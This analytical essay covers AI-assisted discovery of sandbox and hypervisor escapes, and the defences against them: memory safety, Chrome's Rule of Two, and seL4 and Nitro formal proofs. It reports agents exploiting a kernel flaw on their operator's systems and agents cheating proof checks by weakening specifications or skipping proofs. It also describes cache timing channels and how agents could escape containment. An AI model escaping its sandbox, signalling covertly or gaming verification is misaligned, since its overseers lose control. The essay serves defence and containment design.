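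Attackers appear to have used few of the new bugs. About 95,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2026 up to mid-November, and around 200 of them (0.2%) were on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. There is no public evidence of a malicious attack that used PwnEscape. This is reassuring, but CISA's list can include only attacks that someone detected. An investigator who finds an exploit also usually can't tell whether a person or a model discovered the bug it uses.

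### How long did restricted access keep its lead?

Glasswing's partners had a head start only until others could get a comparable model. Part of that lead disappeared almost at once, as AISLE's tests in April showed that small public models could recognise some of the same bugs once someone had picked out the right code. By July, OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find 166 exploitable flaws in Linux. By early October, Paulos Yibelo's small team had used the same model to find PwnEscape. Anyone counting on attackers not having a strong model therefore had about six months at most.

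Sol's safeguards did little to preserve defenders' lead. OpenAI reserves its more permissive cyber models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved defenders. On OpenAI's test of high-risk requests, such as writing exploit chains, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while Sol with reduced safeguards completed 2.0%. But Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at building V8 exploits in OpenAI's standard test. The restriction mostly affects which requests a model accepts, so a user who gets Sol to cooperate gives up little capability.

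Open-weight models matter more in the long run, because attackers can run them privately and remove their safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accurate reports suggest that open-weight models were catching up at finding bugs by October, but they were further behind at building exploits. Kimi built none in Brumley's V8 test, and the open-weight model that Vercel tried before its August contest didn't escape the sandbox. These results suggest that closed models' lead in building escapes lasted at least four months, and there is no good evidence that it had ended by November.

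Defenders used that time very unevenly. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in one Firefox release in April, because it had engineers ready to work on them. Most of the open-source bugs that Anthropic had confirmed were still unfixed seven months after Glasswing began.

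## Can isolation be built so that a more capable attacker gains nothing?

A mathematical proof that the code is correct is the only known way to leave a more capable attacker with nothing to find, and it works only while the proof's assumptions hold. Maintainers can also fix known bugs, remove whole classes of bug, and reduce the code that a confined program can reach. Each of these makes an escape less likely, but a more capable attacker may still find a remaining bug.

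Shimizu (2026) argues in *【PHPはオワコン】AIが書いたコードをなぜ信用できるのか？* that a proof that a program cannot read a certain file holds even against a being a hundred million times more intelligent than people, but that the guarantee is lost if the proof's premises are false.

### Fixing bugs faster than programmers add them

The number of bugs in a program is roughly the rate at which programmers add them multiplied by the average time each survives. If programmers add 20 a month and each survives for three months, the program has about 60. Better models can shorten that time, but some bugs will remain as long as people keep changing the code.

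Google's checks on new Chrome code blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026, which gives a rough idea of how often new bugs are introduced, though nobody knows how many the checks missed. Google says scanning the whole codebase can't keep pace with the browser's development. If checks on each change caught 90% of 20 new bugs a month, two a month would get through, and the 60 bugs in the example would fall to six.

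Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because they can use models to fix bugs in new code before it ships. They compare models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers and which are now a standard defensive tool. But fixing everything that one tool can find gives little protection against a better tool. Syzkaller, a fuzzer, had tested Linux for years before OpenAI's agents found 948 exploitable flaws there.

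### Removing whole classes of bug

Most of Chrome's code is still C++, so Google is trying to make the most common C++ mistakes harmless while moving some of the code to safer languages.

A common mistake is to keep using an object after releasing its memory. An attacker exploits this by filling the released memory with other data. MiraclePtr, a family of replacement pointers, prevents that memory from being reused while one of these pointers still refers to it. Google credits MiraclePtr with a major reduction in such bugs. A related project, MiracleObject, aims to neutralise up to 90% of them on the main thread of Chrome's GPU process, with some loss of speed. Google hasn't yet reported a result.

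Another common mistake is to read or write past the end of a buffer. Older C++ code often handles a buffer's address and size separately, so a programmer can mix up the sizes or forget to check them. A span is a type that stores the two together so the program can check each access. Google reports that 97% of Chrome's first-party code now compiles without warnings under strict rules against unsafe buffers.

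That figure is a percentage of code, so the other 3% could still contain a disproportionate share of the bugs. It also seems to leave out the graphics components ANGLE, Dawn and Skia, where Google is now introducing spans and MiraclePtr. Several of Chrome's recent critical bugs were in ANGLE.

Eliminating every memory error would still leave attackers other bugs to find. Of the 353 security fixes in Chrome 156, 288 were for memory errors and 65 were for other bugs. Chrome's 13-year-old file-reading flaw was probably not a memory error.

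Google expects further protections of this sort to bring diminishing returns within a few years, partly because runtime checks slow the program. In the long term, it plans to use more Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. It is starting with the parts that have had the most bugs, such as data parsers, image decoders and font code.

Apple spent five years building memory protection into its chips, and Calif's researchers bypassed it in under a week with help from Claude Mythos, according to Witts (2026) in *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature*.

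### The Rule of Two

Google can't rewrite all of Chrome at once, so its developers need a way to decide which code is too dangerous. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* lists three properties that make code risky: it handles untrustworthy input, is written in a language without memory safety, and runs with high privilege. The security team generally won't approve new code that has all three.

Suppose Chrome needs to use an image from a website in the privileged browser process. Decoding the image there in C++ would break the rule. Developers could write the decoder in Rust, or decode the image in a sandboxed process and pass on only the pixels. The browser process would then read a very simple format, which leaves much less room for mistakes. Code may also parse input in C++ at high privilege if Chrome can prove cryptographically that the input came from a trusted source, such as Google.

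Chrome doesn't follow the rule everywhere. Chromium acknowledges that its network process on Windows is written in C++, reads data from the internet and has no sandbox by default. By the same definitions, the Linux kernel has all three properties: it is written mostly in C, runs with the highest privilege and accepts system calls from untrusted programs. KVM is part of that kernel and takes input from guests. Under the rule, the boundaries beneath the browser therefore seem to need rewriting even more than the browser does.

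Rust wouldn't be enough by itself, because some programs, including virtual machine monitors, need unsafe sections. Chromium accepts such sections only if they are small, sit behind a safe interface, and have comments that let a reviewer check them without studying the rest of the program. That can be difficult, as the memory error in Firecracker showed. Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic bugs, such as the one in Firecracker's jailer.

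### Rewriting old code with AI

Rewriting millions of lines of C by hand would take too long, so AI translation is an obvious idea. *Heimdall* (2026) tests it on eBPF programs, small programs that administrators load into the Linux kernel, for example to measure its performance. The kernel checks each one before running it.

The models' Rust versions could compile and pass the kernel's check while avoiding Rust's protections. By default, the models wrote unsafe code that recreated the C interface. When translating two monitoring programs, they also copied flaws from the originals, including a read past the end of the intended data and a failure to check whether an operation had worked. Heimdall therefore rejects any translation that breaks a fixed set of rules and returns the offending lines to the model for repair.

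So a translation that merely compiles may carry the old bugs into a language people trust more. A hypervisor would be much harder to check than these programs, which are tiny and do one job each.

### Giving the confined program less to attack

OpenAI's agents found one exploitable flaw for every 3,000 lines of Linux they audited. At that density, QEMU's 1.4 million lines would have about 470 flaws and Firecracker's 50,000 about 17. Firecracker should have far fewer, since it is written in Rust and its devices are simple. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and making a program smaller only reduces the number of flaws in proportion to its size.

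Google's gVisor limits what a container can reach by running a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host. This kernel is written in Go, a memory-safe language. It answers most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. Its attack surface is wide because it has to imitate a large part of Linux, but an attacker who takes it over gains only a restricted process and would normally need another bug to control the host. In Chromium's terms, gVisor handles untrustworthy input but avoids the other two risky properties, an unsafe language and high privilege.

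Counting a monitor's lines of code also leaves out the host code beneath it, where PwnEscape was located. Xen can shrink that host code by moving device emulation and drivers into separate virtual machines. According to CNews, one of Xen's modes also avoids full device emulation by giving guests drivers made for Xen. Not every installation has these options enabled.

Edera's product does without device emulation altogether, but a guest that can send packets still needs some code outside it to handle them.

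Operators can also switch off features they don't need. For example, an operator whose customers don't run hypervisors inside their guests loses nothing by disabling nested virtualization, the feature that exposed Januscape.

### What seL4's proofs cover

The seL4 kernel is small enough that people have proved it correct. It is a microkernel, so it does only a few basic jobs, such as separating programs and passing messages between them. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the verified kernel at about 8,700 lines of C, which makes Linux more than 4,000 times as large.

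The developers first wrote a specification, a mathematical description of what the kernel should do. They then proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows, and checked each step with Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. If the specification doesn't allow writing outside a buffer, no input can cause such a write, including inputs nobody has thought of.

seL4's developers have proved several properties:

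| Property | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does what the specification describes and nothing more |
| Binary correctness | The machine code does what the C code describes |
| Integrity | A program cannot change data without authorisation |
| Availability | A program cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources |
| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn another's information without authorisation |
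| Correct initialisation | The system starts with the access rights its designer described |

Functional correctness holds for every verified configuration of seL4, but the other properties hold only for some. The guarantees also depend on how the designer sets up the system. If two components have write access to each other, the integrity proof doesn't rule out either one modifying the other. Confidentiality holds between groups of threads that seL4 schedules separately, but not necessarily between threads in the same group.

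The developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. They have found defects in versions of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, including those for multicore processors and for Intel's virtualization features, both of which a cloud company would want. The same project produced both kinds of code, so the proof probably explains much of the difference.

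### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where faults could still occur. The proofs assume that the hardware works as the formal model describes. They also assume that a few hundred lines of assembly are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches. They begin after the kernel has started, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. In the part about how the kernel uses its own memory, the developers had to list the necessary conditions themselves, and Isabelle can't check that the list is complete.

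The proofs also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make the card overwrite the kernel, so the guarantee holds only if the drivers for these devices are also proved correct.

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. Suppose two programs aren't allowed to communicate but take turns on the same processor core. One can fill the core's cache with its own data or leave the cache alone, and the other can tell which by timing its own memory accesses. By repeating this, the first program can send the second a message one bit at a time without the kernel detecting it.

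To stop this, a kernel has to give each program its own part of the cache, or clear the cache and wait a fixed time before switching programs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the Intel-compatible and Arm processors in an earlier study had no instruction for clearing many of the components involved, so some channels on those machines would have stayed open whatever the kernel did. An experimental RISC-V processor now has the missing features, and Sison's group is working on a proof for hardware like it.

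Sison describes another gap, between the specification and seL4's reference manual. Programmers rely on the manual's description of each system call, but nobody had fully proved that the specification matches it, so the kernel could meet its specification and still behave in ways they don't expect. The hard cases are calls that wait for another program, because other programs can make any number of calls in the meantime. In mid-2026, Sison's group had almost finished the proofs for a few of these.

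### A verified component at Amazon

Amazon has applied formal proofs to a commercial hypervisor. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, by Saidi, describes a small component that controls all access to a guest's memory, processor state and devices. Amazon wrote it in Rust and runs it on all servers with its Graviton5 processors. The rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through this component, so Amazon can concentrate its proofs there.

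Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proofs cover only part of one component. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list as verified the operations that create and manage virtual machines, control of guest power, and some error handling. They had not yet verified the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. The interrupt controller is an important omission because Hyunwoo Kim found ITScape in KVM's version of it for Arm processors, the family that includes Graviton.

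The models and proofs for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine run to about 330,000 lines, up from about 260,000 in the 2025 announcement. The proofs hold only if the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, whereas the proofs for some seL4 configurations don't depend on a compiler being correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

### Can AI write the proofs?

People have verified so little software mainly because proofs take so much work. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. They trained a small model on existing seL4 proofs, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems whose proofs they had held back. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4, but on a different set of 340 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software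 Verification* reports up to 77.6% on another seL4 benchmark.

In these tests, people had already chosen the theorems and many of the smaller results needed to prove them. Proving a new kernel correct would also require that work, though general-purpose agents may be able to do much of it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex outperformed systems designed specifically to write proofs. The developers of F*, a language for verified programs, say in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* that since late 2025 agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

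The largest recent example is in cryptography. In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved key security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Human experts reviewed every specification, and agents wrote the proofs. When the researchers put back two old bugs, the system proved that the faulty versions were insecure.

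Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* adds that the agents worked on the finished machine code. They wrote 5.3 million lines to connect its instructions to the specification, and over a million more about the protocol itself. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that the proof didn't cover the whole app. The same method could in principle apply to a kernel, but a kernel also has to handle interrupts, devices and many programs running at once.

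As proofs take less effort, security depends more on the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software and proved 49,280 claims about it. Supervising the agent took a twentieth to a fortieth of the effort of verifying the code by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4's proof, warn that AI-written specifications could give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

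*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) assumes that an agent may also cheat by weakening a specification until it means nothing, inserting commands that skip part of a proof, or exploiting a bug in the checker. Its safeguards include a small trusted checker and human review of the specifications. So a person still has to decide what "isolated" means, but doesn't have to read millions of lines of proof.

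Proofs that are easier to produce could also help with new code. Every change to a verified program can require changes to its proof, which is manageable for seL4 but would be very hard for a browser that changes daily. If agents could repair proofs as quickly as programmers change code, projects could reject any change that lacked a proof. Nobody has shown this at the scale of Chrome or Linux.

### Confining an AI system

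OpenAI's agents have already exploited a Linux kernel flaw on the company's own systems during internal tests, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*. A capable agent in a sandbox may be as good at finding bugs as the tools its operator used to check that sandbox. The operator should therefore assume that the agent could find a bug in any part of the boundary that hasn't been proved secure, and limit what the agent could do after escaping.

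Running the agent on a separate physical machine is a simple precaution. If the agent takes over that machine, it still can't reach other customers' virtual machines or use the processor's cache to signal to an outside program. The operator can also keep passwords and keys elsewhere. Shimizu's experimental web server, which runs on seL4, keeps its encryption keys away from the part that runs scripts, so a flaw in the script interpreter shouldn't expose them. The server is also meant to check a mathematical proof before running each script, but that feature isn't ready yet.

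Network access needs similar care. During its internal AI scans of Chrome, Google intercepts every network request and allows only approved combinations of program and destination. Such a filter would also help after an escape, provided it runs on a different machine from the agent.

If an agent helps to write or prove the code that will confine it, the final check on that work should also run on a system the agent can't change. The tools in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* run under the same user account as the agents. They stopped the attacks that the researchers tried, but they can't guarantee that an agent won't deliberately disable them.

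Even a complete proof of isolation wouldn't limit what an agent does with the access it has by design. An agent that writes software for use outside the sandbox can affect other machines without breaking any rule that the hypervisor enforces. Containing the agent then also depends on whoever reviews that software.
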